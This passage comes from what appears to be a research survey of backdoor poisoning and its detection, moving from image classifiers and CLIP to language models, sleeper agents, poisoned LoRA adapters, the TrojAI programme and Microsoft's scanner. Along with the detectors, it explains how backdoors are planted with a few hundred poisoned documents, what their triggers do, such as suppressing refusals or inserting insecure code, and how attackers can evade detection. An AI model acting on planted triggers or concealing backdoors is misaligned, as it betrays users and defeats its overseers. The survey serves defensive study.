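The comparison by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. SAM-Beatrix applies the Beatrix detector to a network trained with SAM, so the poisoned data is the same and only the training differs. In the five settings below 1%, the average detection rate rose from 28% with Beatrix to 63% with SAM-Beatrix. But against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 at a 1% rate, detection fell from 96% to 73%.

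Most studies do not separate these causes, because they change the rate and the attack together. In the CSO study, Neural Cleanse detected 90% of the models poisoned at 0.1%, which had a visible patch as the trigger, and 26% of those poisoned at 5%, which had the subtle warping of WaNet. Because the triggers differed, this result does not show that more poison makes a backdoor harder to find. *Mithridates* (2023) explains why such pairings are common. Each added requirement on an attack, such as correct labels or a faint trigger, leaves the network less to learn from, so the attacker needs more poisoned samples. A fair comparison would run the same attack on the same data set at several rates.

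### When rare poison is easier to find

Detection can still work when less than 1% of the data is poisoned, and the clearest evidence comes from models that match images with captions. Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of the training pairs for CLIP, and old statistical methods for finding outliers detected the poisoned pairs almost perfectly.

The simplest method draws a random batch of images and measures how far each one's activations lie from those of its *k*-th nearest neighbour. CLIP places the poisoned images in a small region of their own because they share a trigger. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 that contains one poisoned image has a 90% chance of containing no other. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then all clean and far away. At higher rates, the batch contains other poisoned images, so the distance shrinks.

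A refinement called the simplified local outlier factor also considers how crowded the surroundings are. If *d*ₖ(*q*) is the distance from image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, the score is

SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*ₖ(*q*) / *d*ₖ(*o*)

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours *o*. A clean image in a sparse region might have a distance of 0.6, like its neighbours, and scores 1. A poisoned image with a distance of 0.9, whose neighbours have distances of 0.3, scores 3.

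With a ResNet-50 as the image part of CLIP, SLOF had an AUROC of 0.999 against a patch attack at a poison rate of 0.01%, and at least 0.987 against eight other attacks at rates of 0.01% or 0.1%. The clean-label attack, at 0.07%, was harder to detect. With a vision transformer, SLOF's AUROC against it was only 0.71, but the attack succeeded on just 19% of images. ABL, a detector designed for ordinary classifiers, did much worse, with AUROCs from 0.24 to 0.65 over both types of network. It looks for samples on which the network makes unusually small errors during training.

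Distance to clean images cannot be the whole explanation for detection, because Huang and colleagues report that the method still works at a 10% poison rate. If it were, the method should fail at high rates, since with *k* = 16, as in their illustration, a poisoned image would have 16 poisoned neighbours in an average batch once the rate exceeds about 1.6%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, use the captions as well. Their detector, CASCADE, assumes that the attacker has replaced the captions of poisoned images with sentences about the target class. It works in two stages:

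1. Use a captioning model to estimate what each image's caption should be, and compare this with the actual caption. Set aside the pairs that clearly match as clean, and treat the 100 worst mismatches as known poison.
2. Compare the captions of all remaining pairs with those 100. Poisoned captions resemble one another because they all describe the target class.

The second stage turns this similarity into a p-value. Let *a* be a caption's average distance from the 100 reference captions, and *a*ᵢ the same measure for reference caption *i*, compared with the other 99. Then

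*p* = (1 + number of *a*ᵢ that are at least *a*) / 101.

If the defender sets the limit at 2%, CASCADE accepts a caption as clean when it is further away than every reference caption, because its *p* is then 1/101, or about 0.01. In theory, the method then misses at most 2% of the poisoned pairs that reach this stage, whereas Xian and colleagues' guarantee for run-time detectors limited false alarms. CASCADE's guarantee requires the 100 reference pairs to be typical of all the poison, which is doubtful because the first stage picks them for being extreme.

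At a poison rate of 0.5%, CASCADE's AUROC was 0.9999 against seven of nine attacks and about 0.94 against the other two. At rates between 0.3% and 0.6%, it caught more than 98% of the poisoned data. At 10%, the AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.981, so a higher rate did not make detection easier. Attacks that both weakened the mismatch between image and caption and varied the wording lowered the average AUROC from 0.987 to 0.939.

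To catch all the poison, CASCADE had to flag an average of 5.8% of the clean pairs. In a set of three million pairs with 0.5% poison, that would mean discarding about 173,000 clean pairs along with the 15,000 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 7.9% for DAO, a relative of SLOF that Huang and colleagues had also tested, but some of their figures for DAO cannot be right. They report that it catches all the *BadNets* poison while flagging 2.1% of the clean pairs, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.979, but the AUROC they give is 0.953.

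Rare poison is not always harder to find in ordinary classifiers either. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested each of its attacks on CIFAR-10 at poison rates from 1% to 10%. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and ABL were all sensitive to the rate, and STRIP was less so. The paper's own method, Cognitive Distillation, performed slightly worse against four attacks when the rate rose above 5%. The experiment did not include rates below 1%, which would have been worth testing because most of the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time at 1%.

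### What a low rate costs the attacker

*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a trade-off in which less poison makes a backdoor harder to detect but also less effective and easier to remove. An attacker who uses less poison therefore risks ending up without a working backdoor. The paper argues that researchers have probably underestimated defences by testing detection and removal separately, since a backdoor has to survive both.

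An attack can fail quickly as the poison rate falls. Lin and colleagues report that an older attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes succeeded on 92.9% of triggered images at a poison rate of 0.62%, but on only 0.4% at 0.16%. At the lower rate, their own attack still succeeded on 72% when the victim trained a ResNet-18, but on only 5% when the victim trained a vision transformer on the same kind of poisoned data. Someone who poisons public data usually does not know which network the victim will train, so they may need extra poison to be safe.

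Tests of two removal methods, fine-pruning and NAD, gave mixed evidence that less poison makes a backdoor easier to remove. Fine-pruning lowered the backdoor's success rate by 7.8 points at a poison rate of 0.16% and by 3.6 points at 0.62%, as the trade-off predicts. NAD lowered it by 4.9 points at the lower rate and 7.0 at the higher one. Neither method came close to removing the backdoor at any poison rate tested.

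The trade-off also applies only to attackers who are limited to poisoning data. An attacker who can change the model's parameters directly, such as the supplier of a finished model, does not have to choose a poison rate. *Pick your Poison* found that its own defences had limits against this kind of attacker.

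## Detecting backdoors in language models, from 2023

### Why text is harder to search

Trigger inversion suits images because pixel values vary continuously. A search can brighten a patch slightly, check whether the target class became more likely and continue in the better direction. Text consists of discrete tokens, so it can't be adjusted gradually in this way. Trying every string is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ strings of five tokens. Many detectors therefore search among embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens, and then have to convert the result back into real words. Some triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or the mention of a certain person rather than a fixed string.

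Free-form output causes a second problem. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD test each class and look for one that stands out. A text classifier has a list of classes to test, but a model that generates free text does not. The attacker may want it to produce a particular sentence, insecure code, a hostile tone or an answer to a request it should refuse. The defender has to guess which behaviour to look for, or find a sign of tampering that does not depend on the behaviour.

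### A number of documents instead of a percentage

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on much smaller data sets. Earlier studies of poisoning during the first stage, called pretraining, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

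Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

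With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If *N* is the number of poisoned documents, *L* their average length and *D* the number of training tokens, the poisoned share of the text is

*N* × *L* / *D*.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

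| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

As models grow, the percentage of training documents an attacker must poison falls, while the number stays the same. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have to poison about 155,000 documents for the largest model, over 600 times as many as the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data.

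The effect varied somewhat with model size. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and most weakly with 250 documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

A small fixed number of poisoned documents also makes the defender's search harder. If documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens, the set would contain 260 million of them. A filter with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 260,000 clean documents to find 250 poisoned ones.

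Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to implant the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that secretly call software tools, reports 161 training runs on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The study counts a backdoor as installed if it works on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, and even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When they were at least as numerous as the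 poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

Harmful actions by agents were even harder to plant during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens that included 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to plant a trigger for gibberish. After all later training, the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the figure was 20%. Each setting had only one training run.

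The amount of clean data can also affect whether a model learns a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. When it trained on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it answered him in German at most 4% of the time. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the batches used for each weight update contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better guide than their percentage, but no single number applies to every backdoor.

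### How strongly the attacker trained the backdoor

Backdoors that work equally well can differ in how easily a detector finds them. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* by varying how intensely a model learned from its poisoned data. They used RoBERTa-base, a type of text classifier common before chatbots, on film reviews and hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

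| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("conservative") | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the backdoor worked 70% of the time | 74% to 91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the backdoor worked 70% of the time | 75% to 98% |
| Strong ("aggressive") | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 100%, but 75% in one of six cases |

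The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. Accuracy on clean text was almost the same under all three settings.

Yan and colleagues ran three detectors that had done well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion. Meta Classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from simple statistics of their weights, such as the average and spread in each layer, using 100 example models, half of them backdoored. On 140 models from the TrojAI competition, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 96% of the clean ones, DBS caught 69% and passed 83%, and Meta Classifier caught 69% and passed 100%.

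The controlled test compared weak, moderate and strong training across 18 combinations of two data sets, three triggers and three detectors. In 12 of them, backdoors were harder to detect after both weak and strong training than after moderate training. On hate speech, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% in the most extreme case. PICCOLO detected almost no backdoors on film reviews even after moderate training, a weakness that was not visible in its average competition score.

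Very weak and very strong training defeat detectors for different reasons. Trigger inversion searches for a string that gives a low error when the attacker's label is treated as correct. In a case study with the sentence trigger, the error at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training but 5.0 after weak training, so the search might reach the true trigger without flagging it. After strong training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar strings, so the search had no gradient to follow. Strong training also moved the weights so far that they no longer resembled the examples used to train Meta Classifier.

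The results for strong training are a counterexample to the pattern in the image experiments, where stronger backdoors were generally easier to find and sharpness-aware training raised detection rates. The weak setting is consistent with the concern about poison rates below 1%, but it also changed the learning rate and the stopping point, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the poison rate. The experiment also measured detection only on backdoored models, so it does not show whether a more lenient threshold would have caught the missed ones without raising too many false alarms.

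### Odd models and hidden triggers

The classifiers in that test had two possible labels. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead studied models that generate free text, and released about 800 backdoored ones with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the model stops refusing requests, becomes hostile in tone, labels harmful requests as safe or turns against one named person. Poison rates were 1%, 5% or, in most cases, 10%, so the collection does not test detection at lower rates.

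The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trigger and no clean version of the model. In a post accompanying the paper, Hughes and colleagues defend the assumption that the behaviour is known, arguing that a defender who searched for any phrase with a strong effect would find countless harmless ones. For example, writing "Respond Spanish:" before a question makes almost any model answer in Spanish, much as a backdoor would.

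If a backdoor is known to suppress refusals, one test is to look for changes in how the model represents refusal. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in its activations. Hughes and colleagues compared the strength of this direction, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored models. The values were nearly identical in some models and slightly lower in the middle layers of others, a gap too small for a detector to use. This is probably because a backdoored model must still refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent, so its refusal mechanism stays in place and only the trigger bypasses it.

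They also tried to find the trigger with GCG, the prompt search that Li and colleagues had adapted for their pruning method. It looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found jailbreaks, which make a model answer harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it, but never a planted trigger. GCG rewards any string with the desired effect, and the attacker's trigger is only one of many such strings. A version that also rewarded weakening the refusal direction found more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers.

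A simple look-up seemed to do better. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list and inserted every token where the trigger belonged, whereas a defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. The method also cannot find a backdoor that is set off by the mention of a person rather than by a special word.

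A trigger's first-place ranking can also be meaningless. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger hardly differed from the other tokens. In another, which answered harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Some of the backdoors were also too weak to find. The best hostile-tone backdoor worked on only 5% of prompts in the seven-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest.

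To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let *h* be the activations at a chosen layer and *d* the refusal direction, so that *B* = *h* · *d* measures how strongly the model tends to refuse. They then calculate

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

where θ stands for the weights of the last layers and *x* for the input. *M* shows how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises this link in one number. For a candidate string *c*, the score is

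ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*).

Suppose σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request alone, 9 when a jailbreak follows it and 2 when the trigger follows it. Dividing by the value for the request alone gives scores of 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. The jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse, but the same weights still govern refusal, whereas the trigger bypasses them. Discarding candidates with a score above 0.8 removed most of the effective strings that were not triggers and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

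According to the post, this scan recovered the trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the scan, because it ranks candidates from a list and can succeed only if the list contains the trigger, while GCG has to build a string from scratch. The result shows that curvature helps a defender recognise a trigger already among the candidates, but finding the trigger in the first place remains the harder problem.

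It was much easier to notice that something was wrong. Many models had become vulnerable to all kinds of jailbreaks. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by −7.5 to +10 points, while average performance over four tests changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Hughes and colleagues measured these changes against models fine-tuned on the same data without poison, which the defender in their scenario does not have. Careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so an odd result justifies a closer look or a decision not to use the model, but does not show that somebody planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues add that a competent attacker would avoid such visible damage.

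### Probes on sleeper agents

Testing for backdoors with the refusal direction failed when models had not received the trigger. An earlier experiment that examined activations while the trigger was present had very different results. By January 2024, Anthropic researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year, then inserted security flaws into code or wrote hostile messages. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

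In April 2024, many of the same researchers tested whether a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two gives a direction *v*, and the score of any new prompt is

*h* · *v*

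where *h* holds the activations for that prompt. The score separated prompts that set off the hidden behaviour from those that did not with an AUROC above 0.99.

The probe needed access to the activations and a question suited to the hidden behaviour, but it didn't need the trigger or an example of that behaviour. Asking about danger assumes that the model represents its hidden behaviour as dangerous, which is plausible for sabotaged code but less so for a slight bias towards a product. The researchers warned that their method of planting the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect.

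Like STRIP, the probe classifies inputs, so a buyer who has only ordinary prompts cannot use it to find a backdoor. The probe had access to triggered prompts, which may explain why it succeeded and the refusal test in *ToxScreen* failed, although the two used different models and directions.

An attacker could also train a backdoored model to keep its activations on ordinary prompts the same as a clean model's, which would defeat any test that compares them. When Hughes and colleagues trained such models, backdoors that changed the tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs in which training ruined the model. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% under ordinary training.

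### When the signal appears in a poisoned adapter

People often share a fine-tuned language model as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a large public model behaves. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned adapters that label a user's prompt as either harmless or an attempt to manipulate an AI system. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, made the adapter label manipulation attempts as harmless.

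The detector puts various phrases in front of known manipulation attempts and measures how often each phrase makes the adapter miss them. If *r*ₚ is this rate for phrase *p*, the main score is

gap = largest *r*ₚ − average *r*ₚ.

If one of 20 phrases works half the time and the others never do, the average rate is 0.025 and the gap between the highest rate and the average is 0.475. The average rate serves as a second score, which detects backdoors that respond to many phrases.

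Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. In the table, "related phrases" are other references to internet standards. None of the tests includes the trigger itself, and each gap comes from a single adapter.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B model: attack success | 1.5B: gap with related phrases | 1.5B: gap without them | 7B model: attack success | 7B: gap with related phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
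| 0 | 2% | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0% | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 58% | 0.382 |
| 15 | 25% | 0.222 | 0.066 | 92% to 100% | 0.824 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.448 | 0.054 | 100% | 0.847 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.718 | 0.318 | 100% | 0.739 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.711 | 0.277 | 100% | 0.710 |

With five poisoned examples out of 551, a poison rate of 0.9%, the smaller model's adapter looked clean and effectively was, because the backdoor did not work. The signal appeared together with the backdoor. In the larger model, the same poison rate produced a backdoor that worked 58% of the time, and the detector found it easily. Results at this rate depend heavily on chance, since the backdoors in two more adapters for the larger model, also trained with five poisoned examples, worked only 3% and 15% of the time.

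Detection worked with related phrases because the smaller model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by any number. With 50 poisoned examples, new RFC references triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with 17% for references to other technical standards in the same form.

Lelle also tested 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples and set the threshold just above the scores of four clean adapters. The detector caught all 30 when it used related phrases. Without them, it caught 25 using the gap and 26 using the average rate. All the adapters it missed had fewer than 20 poisoned examples. Four clean adapters are too few to establish a false positive rate, which could be as high as about 53%.

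The gap failed completely when Lelle changed the trigger to a phrase about an administrator's permission, because the backdoor did not respond to any other kind of phrase on the list. With Llama 3.2 1B as the base model, the adapter learned to respond to the ordinary word "per" instead of "RFC". A defender cannot know in advance which part of an unknown trigger a model will learn.

Inspecting the weights avoids this guesswork. One test measures how much the size of the weight changes varies across an adapter's parts. On the smaller model, it separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, but on the 7B model its AUROC fell to 0.65 because random differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison.

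### Looking for the output instead of the trigger

Several newer detectors look for the response a trigger produces instead of searching for the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier example called BAIT. A backdoored model has learned a fixed response so well that each word in it strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT starts from each token in the vocabulary and checks whether the same continuation stays highly probable after many unrelated prompts. This requires about 100,000 starting points instead of 10²⁵ strings. On 153 models, its average AUROC was 0.98, versus about 0.61 for older methods. Attackers can defeat it by weakening the link between the first words of the response and the rest.

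ICLScan instead tests whether a model learns a second backdoor from examples in the prompt. A backdoored model learns the new trigger from a small minority of examples, while a clean model follows the majority. The method reached an AUROC near 1 with 10 to 20 queries, but the defender must already know what kind of response the attacker wants.

Hasan and Hossain's own method needs only the model's text output. It sends the model an ordinary prompt, uses the answer as the next prompt and repeats this up to ten times. The conversation drifts towards the data used for fine-tuning and may include a trigger by chance. They tried 20 starting prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, on each of six backdoored models. The loops found backdoors in five models and in 19.2% of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Repeating the same prompt found a backdoor in only one combination.

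If each prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of detecting the backdoor, 20 prompts would miss a model only 1.4% of the time. But one of the six models went undetected, which suggests that some models are much harder to catch than the average implies. The test models also favoured the method, because their training data covered eleven kinds of attack and taught them to print openly malicious text. The loops produced two false alarms, which disappeared when Hasan and Hossain stopped after four steps.

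For models that describe images, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, use a side effect of poisoning. If an attacker trains a model to say "dog" whenever the trigger appears, the model also becomes slightly more inclined to say "dog" in general. Normally the picture outweighs this habit. *HalluProbe* adds heavy noise to the picture and then exaggerates the difference the noise makes. For each possible next token *y*, it calculates

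(1 + λ) × score(*y*, noisy picture) − λ × score(*y*, clear picture)

where λ was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the clear picture shows a skier and gives "skier" a score of 9 and "dog" a score of 2, while the noisy one gives them 6 and 5. The results are 3 for "skier" and 8 for "dog", so the model describes a skiing dog.

The method also produces a description with such errors suppressed and keeps only the words that appear in the exaggerated version but not in this one. It collects these words over 100 pictures, and the score is the most common word's share of them minus the second most common word's share. If "dog" makes up 6% of the words and the next word 2%, the score is 0.04. Guo and colleagues flag a model that scores above 0.023, a threshold they set using other models known to be backdoored or clean.

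Guo and colleagues tested three models with about eight billion parameters against six attacks, using 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions for each of the 18 combinations. *HalluProbe* classified 87.5% to 97.9% of the models correctly and detected 79% to 100% of the backdoored ones. Its accuracy was not above 90% in four combinations, contrary to the abstract's claim. An adapted version of STRIP was about as accurate as guessing (48% to 56%) against a trigger that shifts the colours of the picture, even though the researchers gave it triggered inputs. Neural Cleanse was also close to guessing against this trigger, at 50% to 56%.

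The main tests used a poison rate of 5%. When Guo and colleagues varied the rate for a simple patch trigger, detection rose quickly at low rates and approached its maximum before the attack success rate did. Lelle's phrase test detects a backdoor by triggering it, so it depends on how well the backdoor works. *HalluProbe* instead measures a habit that training leaves behind, which may become visible while the backdoor is still unreliable. However, Guo and colleagues' experiment counted only backdoored models and does not establish that the method finds a backdoor before it works at all.

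The habit must also involve a recognisable word, but a backdoor that stops a model from refusing or makes its tone hostile might not favour any single word. An honest developer who fine-tunes a model on pictures of dogs might also produce the same bias as an attacker.

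## Checking models from third parties

Someone who buys a model, or downloads one from a public repository, usually gets either the weights or only an interface for sending inputs and reading outputs. They may have a few clean samples but seldom the training data. Hughes and colleagues note that an attacker may already have deleted the poisoned data.

Buyers mostly can't use sample-level detection. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SCR search a training set for poison, but the buyer either has no training set or has one that the supplier may not have used. The table shows which methods a buyer can run with each kind of access.

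| What the buyer has | Judging the model before use | Checking inputs during use |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers or predicted labels | Output loops; ICLScan, if the buyer knows which behaviour to look for | SCALE-UP |
| Output probabilities as well | BAIT | STRIP |
| The weights, often with some clean samples | Neural Cleanse, ABS, MM-BD | IBD-PSC |
| Access to the model's internals, plus other models known to be clean or backdoored | Meta Classifier, head random probing | – |
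| The training data | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCR | – |

### The TrojAI programme

A US government programme called TrojAI tested model-level detectors under roughly the conditions a buyer faces. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitive rounds. Research teams wrote the detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models to test them on, about half of them backdoored.

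In each round, NIST published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept others hidden for the test. The detectors ran on NIST's machines without internet access, so nobody could inspect a hidden model by hand. Many rounds also had another hidden set, which showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

| Round | Published models | Hidden test models |
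|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

NIST published fewer models over time partly because it wanted detectors that a user could adapt to a new kind of model with very few examples. In some later rounds, it provided only one clean model and one backdoored model.

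The programme also later changed its scoring from cross-entropy to AUROC. Detectors had to give each model a probability of being backdoored, and cross-entropy penalised them by the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer. A detector that gave a clean model a 90% chance of being backdoored lost 2.3 points, while one that gave it 99.9999% lost 13.8, although both had made the same mistake. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection. AUROC avoids this problem but leaves the buyer to choose a threshold.

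### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Two approaches came to dominate the competition. Weight analysis, which Meta Classifier uses, looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights. It is fast, needs no inputs, and worked best on small models for which the teams had examples to compare. Trigger inversion takes much more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint for weight analysis to detect.

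Weight analysis is much easier if an attacker fine-tuned a well-known public model, because a defender can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Two models trained from scratch differ almost everywhere because they start from different random values. NIST therefore trained models from scratch where it could, but this was too expensive for large language models, so those rounds used fine-tuned ones. A buyer who knows which public model a supplier started from should be able to subtract its weights in the same way.

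According to Hasan and Hossain, the top entry in the April 2024 language-model round was BAIT, a method related to trigger inversion. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger.

When labelled examples were scarce, one of the most successful methods was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then measure how much the suspect model differed from them. Backdoored models showed discrepancies with their students. Most teams adapted their detectors to work with few or no backdoored examples.

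### What did not transfer

Detectors easily became too specialised for the round they were built for. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and adapting one to a new field took considerable work. Within a field, many detectors coped well with new network designs and data sets but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. Similarly, in experiments by Yan and colleagues, detection rates collapsed when they changed how intensely a text classifier learned its backdoor. This sensitivity is a serious problem for buyers, who seldom know which settings the supplier used.

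Combining several detectors improved results on the test models but did not always improve them on the additional hidden sets. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team.

The rounds also favoured strong backdoors. For the language-model round of April 2024, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues used some of the many models NIST had trained but left out to test whether weaker backdoors are harder to find. In a question-answering round from 2023, most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a success measure from 0 to 1, while the official round had required more than 0.75. The detectors' AUROC fell by a median of less than 0.05 on these models. In the language-model round, however, four teams had ranked the official test models perfectly, but their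 results on a set with 12 weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

Both language-model sets are very small, so these figures are rough. The training runs used poison rates of 1% and 2%, so the figures do not measure detection below 1%.

False alarms troubled the programme throughout. Some clean models had learned shortcuts that worked like triggers, as the antlers did in *ABS*, and some simply made many mistakes of one kind. In its last year, TrojAI also tested ways to repair a model without knowing whether it was backdoored. It scored each repair as

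fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of general ability kept)

so a perfect repair scores 1. In a results table for language models from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and NIST's example submission scored 0.45.

### What organisations scan for

Microsoft's security blog post *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways to tamper with a language model. An attacker can hide in the model's files malicious code that runs when somebody loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code. Microsoft says it offers this kind of scan for prominent models in Foundry, its model platform, and public repositories usually scan for unsafe code too. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights. A malware scan doesn't detect this backdoor because the file contains only numbers.

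Microsoft has built a scanner for learned backdoors in language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Look for strings of characters that keep recurring in the outputs.
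3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers, put each one in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The method depends on memorisation. Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, and backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples especially readily, often including the trigger. The search can therefore cover just the few strings that the model produces instead of every possible string.

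The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are constants that balance the three terms, and a low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate when the model processes it. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the prompt. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what to write, the same clue that STRIP uses. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate makes the model abandon its usual answer.

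The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote a fixed hostile sentence when given the trigger. It detected 36 of them, as well as five of six models trained to write insecure code. Most misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

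The scanner outperformed BAIT and ICLScan on the same model families. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83% of the backdoored versions, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. The comparison with BAIT may not be exact, because no whole number out of the 12 models listed comes to 77%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method needs no knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final verdict depends on a measure suited to that behaviour. For backdoors that make the model produce a fixed sentence, they measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For insecure code, they used a program that looks for security flaws. A backdoor that makes a model slightly biased towards one company would need another measure.

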